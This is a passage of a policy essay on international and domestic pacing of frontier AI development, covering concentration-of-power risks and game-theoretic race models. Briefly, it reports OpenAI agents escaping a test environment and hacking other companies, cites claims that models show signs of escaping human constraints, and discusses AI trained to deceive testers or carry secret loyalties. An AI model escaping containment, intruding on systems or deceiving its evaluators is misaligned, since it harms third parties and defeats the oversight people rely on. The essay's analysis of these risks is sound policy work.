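The strongest push for international limits in 2026 came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement does not call for a pause, and its argument is that no single company or country can slow down alone. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

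A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a September letter, state lawmakers asked the laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing their work, with independent verification, but wrote that it should not replace government action (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such a framework could test verification methods that a treaty would need, but American state lawmakers cannot bind a Chinese laboratory to it.

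The White House has not taken up the idea of binding limits. Early in November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A limit that applied to both countries might meet his condition about China, but it would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to robust regulation.

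Chinese official writing has become more alarmed about AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not commit China to accepting inspectors, and because China is behind, it has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But if the party's leaders believe the essay's warnings, they also have a safety reason to want a limit.

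American policy, meanwhile, is closer to pursuing dominance. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By 3 December Congress was considering stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Such controls may lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for testing, but they also give China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips. If it succeeds, a future treaty could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers to show how much computing power China has.

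## The case against concentrating control

Anyone with the power to stop every developer in a country could also abuse that power, or make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Critics therefore think central control could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Most of their arguments are about a single project or state ownership. A common rule leaves developers separate, so only some of these objections apply to it.

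### From one project to a permanent dictatorship

Forethought's doubts about merging the Western AGI developers mainly concern what might happen once there were no rival projects. The merged project would have all the companies' chips and staff, and would escape some of the pressures they face. A company that secretly biased its AI in its own favour would risk losing customers to a less biased product, and its competitors would have the skill and the motive to expose the bias.

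People outside the project would probably have worse AI. Competing companies try to sell better systems sooner and for less money, because otherwise a rival will. A monopoly could keep its best system to itself without losing customers. Forethought considers this a serious problem, since future systems may greatly increase what their users can do. If the project had a system that could break into almost any computer network, and everyone else's systems were two years older, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would find it hard to hold the project to account.

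The project would also grow closer to the government. The president has limited time, and a single project would get more of it than each of five companies would. The project would gain access to government resources that have nothing to do with AI, and the government would come to rely on the project. Neither would then be in a good position to check the other.

Concentrating control makes a coup easier. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI system serve one person or group while it appears to serve its official owner. A few insiders could build such a loyalty into a system that the army and the police later adopted. Experts at a competing company might discover it, but if there were only one project, few people outside it would know how to look.

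Dictatorships have usually ended because rulers depend on other people. Soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, officials change sides, and foreign armies invade. A ruler whose AI systems could fight, administer the country and watch the population would depend on people much less. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime controls everyone through surveillance and indoctrination and faces no threat from inside or outside. Humanity would survive but permanently lose the chance to choose something better. A loss that drastic counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

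A coup in one country would leave other countries free, and they might outlast the dictatorship or help to end it. To cause an existential catastrophe, the new rulers would have to hold power indefinitely and also dominate the rest of the world. Each of these steps is less certain than the one before, and Forethought does not put a probability on any of them.

Keeping several companies separate would not remove the danger either. If AI began to improve itself quickly, the leading company might pull so far ahead that it could overpower everyone else. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but thinks there are ways to prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader might also have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. A regulator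 would need enough authority to impose these conditions on the most powerful company in the world, so this argument against a merger is also an argument for a strong regulator.

How much weight power concentration deserves depends partly on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose a merger would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship. If the chance of humanity losing control of AI were otherwise 5 per cent, the merger would have to cut it by two-fifths to offset the added risk. If that chance were 40 per cent, a cut of one-twentieth would be enough. Researchers at Forethought put the risk of doom from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone could agree with everything they say about coups and still favour a merger because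 they think the risk from AI itself is higher.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can catch

A single project run by honest people could still make a disastrous mistake. Suppose a common training method has a hidden fault that teaches models to deceive their testers, and any one team of safety researchers has a 60 per cent chance of finding it in time. A project with one such team would miss the fault 40 per cent of the time, while three developers with one team each, working independently, would all miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³).

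A merged project could employ all three teams, but they might not stay independent. They would probably share tools and assumptions, and they would have the same boss. A researcher helps her employer by announcing a fault in a rival's model, but finding one in her employer's own model may delay a launch that her managers have promised to the president. The project could hire outside auditors and pay rewards for finding faults, but it would control what the auditors saw and could replace them if they objected too strongly.

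Rival developers also make different choices, so if one adopts a training method that turns out badly, another may already have a safer one working. With a single project, every hospital and power company might depend on versions of the same model. A fault would then appear in all of them at once, and they would have no other system to switch to.

This protection works only for mistakes that people survive and can learn from. If one of four laboratories releases a system that kills everyone, the better choices of the other three don't help. Rivalry makes a fault less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead anyway, as in the earlier example of the five firms that each judged a dangerous product for themselves. A developer that finds the hidden fault can fix its own model, but it still has to persuade the other two developers.

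The argument therefore supports keeping several developers who can examine one another's systems, with an authority that can stop all of them when one finds something alarming. A common rule could provide this arrangement, but it could also reproduce the weakness of a single project. If the regulator chose the wrong safety test, every developer would train its models to pass that test and might stop looking for dangers it left out.

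### What planners do not know, and whom they listen to

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to full nationalisation and to softer versions of it. Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and some senior Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or splitting profits.

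Thierer describes markets as a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many firms try different ones and customers choose among them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He notes that hardly anyone had heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, so an official choosing winners then would probably have overlooked them.

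Thierer invokes an older argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours have stopped buying, and a mechanic knows which part keeps breaking. No ministry could collect all this knowledge and keep it up to date, but prices respond to it because people act on what they know.

Prices are much less informative about dangers to people who are not buying or selling. Competition may well show which coding assistant is best, but it usually shows that a product is harmful only after somebody has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is extinction. An authority that only forbids one kind of training run also needs far less knowledge than one that decides what the whole industry should make, though it still has to know which runs are dangerous. Engineers inside the laboratories hold much of that knowledge,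 and it goes out of date quickly. So Hayek's argument is strong against officials who try to direct AI research but weaker against those who set a limit on it.

Thierer gives more specific evidence of capture. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. President Carter later brought him in to deal with this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to abolish it. Thierer also quotes reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned firms suffer from political interference and can become channels for patronage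 and political finance.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's record is a better argument against planning an industry than against regulating its safety. Critics complained that the board protected airlines from competition and kept fares high. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for air safety, and Congress kept it. Thierer himself prefers general regulations and broad taxes to government ownership. However, a captured safety regulator might also excuse companies' recklessness.

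A government that has a stake in a company can have political reasons to keep it running. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government might be just as reluctant to shut a dangerous AI laboratory if thousands of voters worked there, or if it had promised the laboratory would beat China.

Thierer also fears that officials with a stake in AI companies would influence what the companies' systems tell people. He compares this to broadcasting, where the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. If most people got their information from AI, a government with such influence could hide its mistakes, including those in its AI programme. That would weaken voters' control, which Venkatesh's case for public ownership depends on.

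Officials may also be short-sighted. In the online discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft on growth and risk, a reader quotes Shulman's view that individual politicians care much more about their term of office and their careers than about national outcomes. A minister who delays an AI system may lose votes at the next election and would get no credit for preventing a disaster. This undermines the idea that a government would weigh all of its citizens' future losses simply because they are its citizens, though it does not show that officials would do worse than managers, since firms discount the future too.

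One remedy for short-sighted politics is an agency whose heads serve long terms and cannot easily be dismissed, as in many central banks, so that they can make unpopular decisions. But the same protection would make them harder to remove if they became reckless or self-serving, and an agency in control of the most powerful AI would be much more dangerous than one that sets interest rates. People who mainly fear short-sighted politicians will want the agency to be independent, while those who mainly fear a coup will want as many people as possible to be able to overrule it.

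### The growth objection

Cowen's case for markets depends on compounding. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1.5 per cent is only 4.4 times as large. If central control slowed growth even slightly, people in the distant future might be much poorer.

Venkatesh replies that growth cannot compound forever and that capitalism may not deserve all the credit for past growth. He accepts that comparisons such as the one between North and South Korea are some evidence in capitalism's favour, but he thinks another system might be better for growth in future, and notes that economists already worry about stagnation in capitalist economies. He also doubts that more growth will reliably make lives better, because growth has brought factory farming and well-being in surveys has not closely followed national income over time.

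His doubts about capitalism's record are weak evidence that a state monopoly would develop AI as fast as competing firms. The limit to growth is a better reply to Cowen. If a fast economy and a slow one both eventually reach the same limit, the slow one loses some centuries of wealth but not the whole future. This holds only if both survive long enough to reach it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slower growth can make survival less likely. They begin with state risk, the danger that comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The total risk X that humanity faces over its whole future, and its chance S of surviving, are

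X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

S = e^(−X)

The division by Ȧ is important because a society that passes through a dangerous level of technology twice as fast spends half as long there and faces half the risk. Moving faster improves the odds if later technology makes the world much safer; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever at a level with any risk also makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again.

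The paper then adds a planner who, as in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, gives up more consumption for safety as people get richer. Risk rises at first and later falls. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if each doubling of income adds less to well-being than the last. In the paper's illustration, the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

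In their own example, shifting the progress of every technology by ten years changes the odds by less than one percentage point. The effect also depends on a planner who sets safety policy well, so critics who think officials are ignorant, captured or short-sighted should be wary of relying on this part of the argument.

New technologies also bring transition risk, the danger of developing them. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk whenever it happens, speed doesn't affect the total transition risk, and only giving up some experiments reduces it. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, delay may be worth it. Suppose humanity has to get through five dangerous discoveries before it is safe. Working quickly takes 50 years with a 3 per cent risk from each discovery, while working slowly takes 100 years with a 2 per cent risk from each. Existing technology adds risk every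 year until the last discovery.

| Yearly risk from existing technology | Chance of survival, working quickly | Chance of survival, working slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 77.7 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 83.8 per cent | 86.0 per cent |

The better speed depends on how dangerous the world already is. With these figures, the two speeds are about equally good if the existing risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Trammell, replying to a reader of Aschenbrenner's draft, used a much lower figure for the sake of argument: a present risk of 1 per cent per century, most of it from things like existing nuclear stockpiles. He guessed that ending growth might lower this only to 0.8 per cent. At 1 per cent per century, pausing AI for five years would expose humanity to about 0.05 percentage points of risk from everything else. If the pause lowered the danger from AI from 2 per cent to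 1 per cent, that reduction would be about 20 times as large as the other risk.

Delaying AI alone also differs from slowing growth in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study what happens when all technologies speed up or slow down together, and they accept that holding back a dangerous technology while encouraging a protective one may be better than either. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time however fast technology grows, and the risk at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total risk stays finite and humanity may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Supporters of an AI pause usually have something like this example in mind, since they want safety research to catch up.

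In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of the research on this trade-off assumes a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that faster growth increases transition risk when the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Even then, some growth is safer than none as long as existing technology poses any risk.

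Faster, Please! contrasts their work with Charles Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that would help people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger. These arguments count heavily against a worldwide authority that froze technology permanently, but much less against one that made AI developers wait a few years, unless the wait kept being extended or AI was the best hope of preventing some other catastrophe.

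### A project that could only pre-train

Supporters of a single project can reply that good design would limit its power. Forethought discusses rules that would make the project publish what its systems can do and how risky they are. Other rules might stop it from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. Many firms could adapt its models and compete to sell them, so the public would still get good AI at a reasonable price.

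The most developed proposal would confine the project to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, when it learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. The project would also test its models for catastrophic dangers, and would do only as much later training as those two tasks required. More than five private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, turn them into products and sell access. No other developer in the country could increase the computing power used in pre-training, which would prevent a domestic race at that stage. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on political influence, because it would sell nothing to the public.

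The boundary might be hard to keep. The later training allowed under the proposal includes building AI agents that help with the project's own research, and these agents could be among the most capable AI systems in the world. A group planning a coup would want such systems and would not need to sell them. Companies might also make their models much more powerful through later training. The race would then move to that stage, and the project would no longer control how fast AI advanced.

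The project would also decide who received its models and when. It could give a friendly company early access, or withhold its best model from everyone and present the second best as its latest. The companies would be better protected if they held their own copies of the weights, because the project could not cut them off. But this would give thieves five or more extra places to steal the weights from, which would undo much of the security benefit of merging.

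Forethought mainly doubts that the rules for a single project could be enforced. Companies in a competitive market sell their products widely because they would fail if they didn't. A single project would do so only because a policy required it, and a government can reverse a policy. Once the project was powerful enough, its leaders might ignore the rules. The government is supposed to stop them, but the people most tempted to break the rules might be in the government.

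Forethought suggests another design that keeps several projects but requires a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable system. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The good versions of both depend on the American government doing its job well. Centralizing is unlikely to make up for a government's failure to regulate companies, because a government able to keep a single project within its limits could probably also regulate several companies.

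## Whether rivalry or unpaid harm drives the excess risk

The best remedy for reckless development depends on its cause. If firms hurry mainly because a rival might beat them, a rule that slows all of them should help, and so should a merger. If they hurry mainly because other people would suffer most of the harm, a merged firm could be just as reckless, and making developers pay for the danger they create may work better. A private monopoly might even accept a large risk of its own destruction in return for higher profits.

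Economists use models to study how AI firms would behave without competition, because nobody can remove it from the actual industry. In most of the models below, rivalry makes firms less careful. The models differ in how careful a firm would be without rivals, largely because they make different assumptions about what a lone firm gains by hurrying.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later papers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability affect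 who wins more than differences in safety do.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1, and does not mind who wins when e = 0.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε becomes more likely to win by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss:

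se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With two teams and e and µ both set to 1, s is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, with µ still at 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Its own capability | 67 per cent | 83 per cent | 56 per cent |
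| Everyone's capability | 67 per cent | 83 per cent | 42 per cent |

Extra teams add to the danger here because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

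Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This result assumes that the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races in which a small lead only makes victory more likely. In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they explain that teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close. Unless small leads are almost decisive, making capabilities public is often safer than letting each team know only its own.

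In the draft, the losing team's system can also cause harm. Each team then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. This is a form of unpaid harm, and it makes the race more dangerous.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because caution has no downside except delay. Teams that did not care who won would do the same. All the danger therefore comes from the desire to win, but only because the model gives a lone team no other reason to hurry. The model shows how rivalry can cause a disaster, but not how much of the real danger comes from rivalry.

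If the contest motive is the problem, firms could weaken it by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two firms with e = 1 each pledge half, and value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep. This has the same effect as lowering e to two-thirds, which reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 52 per cent when capabilities are public. The firms remain separate and nobody limits their speed. But a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could break its pledge.

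Rivalry can cause too much risk even when a careless developer harms only itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. On average, two careless developers each earn 25 per cent less per round of work than two careful ones. But a careless developer facing a careful one earns 50 per cent more than if both were careful, so carelessness spreads.

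With that speed advantage, and a prize large enough to dominate the developers' decisions, regulation helps if the chance of ruin is between 33 and 78 per cent. If the chance is higher, developers are careful even without regulation. If it is lower, the extra speed is worth the risk to both developers, so a rule requiring care would make them worse off. The lower limit is so high because the model leaves out people outside the race. If a careless developer could also kill those people, a much smaller chance of ruin would justify regulation.

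### When a firm would stop

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* have a reason to keep developing even without a contest, since better technology brings higher profits. Both advance at the same fixed speed, and neither can restart after stopping. While either is still developing, the chance of disaster per unit of time is λ, the hazard rate, which does not fall as the leading firm's technology improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both stop before one occurs, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

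Take a firm that is worth V and whose rival has stopped. If it continues for a short time dt, its future profits grow by a proportion g × dt, which is worth gV × dt. It also has a λ × dt chance of losing V. It should stop as soon as

gV ≤ λV, or simply g ≤ λ

In the paper's notation, g is ∂log π(tᵢ, tⱼ)/∂tᵢ, the proportional growth in the firm's profit π as its own technology tᵢ advances while its rival's, tⱼ, stays the same. If another year of work would raise profits at a rate of 30 per cent, the firm keeps working until the hazard reaches 30 per cent a year.

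The firm's value cancels out, so a rich firm stops no earlier than a poor one with the same growth rate. The discount rate does not appear in the stopping rule either, so Venkatesh's argument that investors care too little about the distant future does not affect it.

The rule omits harm to outsiders because the firm ignores it. If the firm had to pay for harm H to outsiders as well as losing its own value V, it would stop when gV ≤ λ(V + H). If outsiders stood to lose 99 times as much as the firm, the firm would then stop at a hazard one-hundredth as high.

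With two active firms, the most advanced technology ends up between two limits. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it was level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Before that point, even a firm with that belief would continue. Once both firms reach it, either can stop safely, because the other will see this and have no reason to go on. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, which the paper treats as the monopolist's choice. Under competition, development cannot stop earlier than this, because the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue when its rival is more advanced.

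In one of the paper's examples, the prize available to a firm grows at 30 per cent a year as its technology improves, and the firm's share depends on how far ahead it is. The hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at 40 per cent a year. (The model has no set unit of time, so "year" is only for convenience.) These figures determine the chance of disaster before development stops.

| The firm's situation | Hazard when it stops, per year | Stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
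|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the prize is the same however fast it goes | 30 per cent | 1.0 years | 22 per cent |
| Its rival is stuck at the start (lower limit) | 43 per cent | 1.9 years | 44 per cent |
| Its rival is level with it (upper limit) | 80 per cent | 3.5 years | 78 per cent |

Removing the rival reduces the risk from as much as 78 per cent to 22 per cent. That is still enormous, and the firm accepts it purely for higher profits. If the firm also had to pay for harm to outsiders equal to half its own value, it would never start. A firm that was level with a rival and expected that rival to stop would stay out if it had to pay for harm worth three times its own value. Human extinction would harm other people far more than that, so charging firms for the harm could in principle reduce the risk more than removing the rival.

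A fine after the disaster would come too late, so the firm would have to pay beforehand, through a deposit, compulsory insurance or a fee for each dangerous experiment. Tan finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even in his "suicide region", though no company could afford the full deposit he describes.

The stopping rule also changes if the danger continues after development ends, for instance because people go on using the dangerous systems. A firm then stops when

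g ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. A hazard that is high but no longer rising cannot stop the race, since the firms would face the same danger either way. A higher level of danger can even prolong it, because firms that expect to be destroyed soon have little left to protect. Discounting now matters too, and less patient firms race for longer.

### Transparency and trust

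Both limits in the table assume that each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. If firms find out only after a delay, the one that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain.

The delay may have to be very long. In one example, continued racing would bring disaster after a year on average, yet every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping as long as the news takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. The firms will gamble on a late response because they value survival so highly. They need faster news if they are less patient, but can tolerate slower news if the technology is more dangerous.

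Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be reckless and will never stop, whatever the danger. If news takes two years on average and everything else stays the same, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

Below about 9 per cent, both firms always race until disaster strikes. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may either race or stop together. Above 17 per cent, two rational firms become steadily less likely to race for ever, and at 50 per cent the chance that they do is at most about 4 per cent. Modest trust is therefore enough in this example, though the exact thresholds come from invented figures.

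Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can prevent cooperation when trust is low. If each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, and news takes three years, both can still agree to stop on the same day. If news takes one year, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cutting the delay to six months makes cooperation possible again, because a firm can stop first and expect a quick response.

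Firms need less trust in each other to stop on an agreed date than to stop first, provided that checking on a rival is slow enough. A government might therefore help just by naming a date, even before it had strong enforcement powers. But firms that thought their rivals were almost certainly reckless would need an enforceable rule.

### Firms that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and then speed up again, as a real laboratory can over a period of months. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. (This g is unrelated to the profit growth in the stopping rule.) There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time. "Pacing" means keeping up with safety research but not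 going beyond it.

Let α be the growth in a firm's profit when its own technology advances by one unit, and β the loss when its rival's does. If both firms advance together, their profits grow by α − β. Let λ be the hazard once the technology has passed the safe level, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant. The kinds of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compare then depend on two thresholds:

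- if λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can sustain racing but not permanent pacing
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can sustain either
- if λ > (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which are among the paper's illustrative values, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.4 a year, or about a one in three chance of disaster each year, both firms earn more on average by racing than by pacing. A cartel of the two would also prefer racing, so rivalry isn't the cause in this case. The firms race because the profits are worth the danger to them and they ignore everyone else's losses. The thresholds are so high because profits in the example grow extremely fast.

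At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be better off pacing, but either may race because it expects the other to. Rivalry is now the problem, and a common rule would benefit the firms themselves. Bova and colleagues similarly find that firms have more reason to join the pledge they study when the competition is more dangerous. So an industry may welcome regulation when the danger is high and resist it when the danger is lower but still far too high for everybody else.

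Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can sustain pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh also study this case, in which firms can hide a new model for a fixed time before they deploy it. With the same values for α, β and g, and a discount rate of 3 (also from the paper), the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6 only if the hidden period is about a month or less. At a hazard of 0.9, the hidden period can be up to about seven months.

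Evaluators who work inside the laboratories and report on unreleased models would shorten this period, which is a good argument for the inspectors that Amodei and some members of Congress have proposed. Transparency has no drawback in this model, but it does in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms may also fear that a rival is irrational. Inspectors may therefore help most when firms already believe their rivals would respond to restraint.

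### Measuring the two causes

Gan comes closest to measuring rivalry and unpaid harm separately. His model has three laboratories in a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

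When the laboratories race, they spend half of their computing power on this research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, nearly halting the research. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

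One more month of delay costs a laboratory 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the payoff arrives later. It costs another 2.5 per cent because the laboratory becomes less likely to win the prize, which is the contest motive. The total is 2.75 per cent. But the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so the month has to reduce the total danger by three times as much, or about 8.3 per cent, before the laboratory will accept it. (Gan measures danger here by adding up the hazard over time.) Removing either cause, or both, gives these results:

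| What influences the laboratories | Reduction in danger they require for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest motive and hazard externality | 8.3 per cent | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Contest motive alone | 2.75 per cent | 3.1 per cent | About 37 months | 33 per cent |
| Hazard externality alone | 0.75 per cent | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
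| Neither, as under the common rule | 0.25 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest motive accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent, if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if he removes the hazard externality first. The average is 65 per cent. Either cause can look dominant, depending on the order, because the two multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning.

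The answer also changes with the level of danger. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the contest motive accounts for 69 per cent of the difference if he removes it first and 20 per cent if he removes it second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality is now slightly more important than the contest motive.

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The large role of the contest is therefore partly built in, because he attributes to it whatever the other motives cannot explain.

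The method fails for some plausible inputs. Even the strongest contest would not make the laboratories choose a 50 per cent share if the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed was below about 12 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. The risk in a very fast takeoff should be higher, but someone who disagreed could not use Gan's calculation to divide the excess risk between rivalry and unpaid harm.

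The hazard externality in the table also covers only losses that laboratories impose on one another, not the harm to outsiders that worries Venkatesh. We can therefore learn much from Gan's results about what laboratories could gain by coordinating, but very little about how much more careful they would be if they had to pay for harm to the public.

### Partial remedies

In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two also cut theirs, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three make the cut.

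The White House Accord does not slow the race in his model, because each laboratory still chooses its own speed and the reward for being first stays the same. Its audits might still make laboratories spend more on safety. If all three raised safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. It would fall further if they did not respond by racing faster and raising their research share to 75 per cent. The same safety spending under a common rule would cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

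Publishing everything would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its own research on the shared danger. In practice, laboratories would publish some discoveries late and keep others private. Publication would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the technology, neither of which is in the model.

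### How many firms

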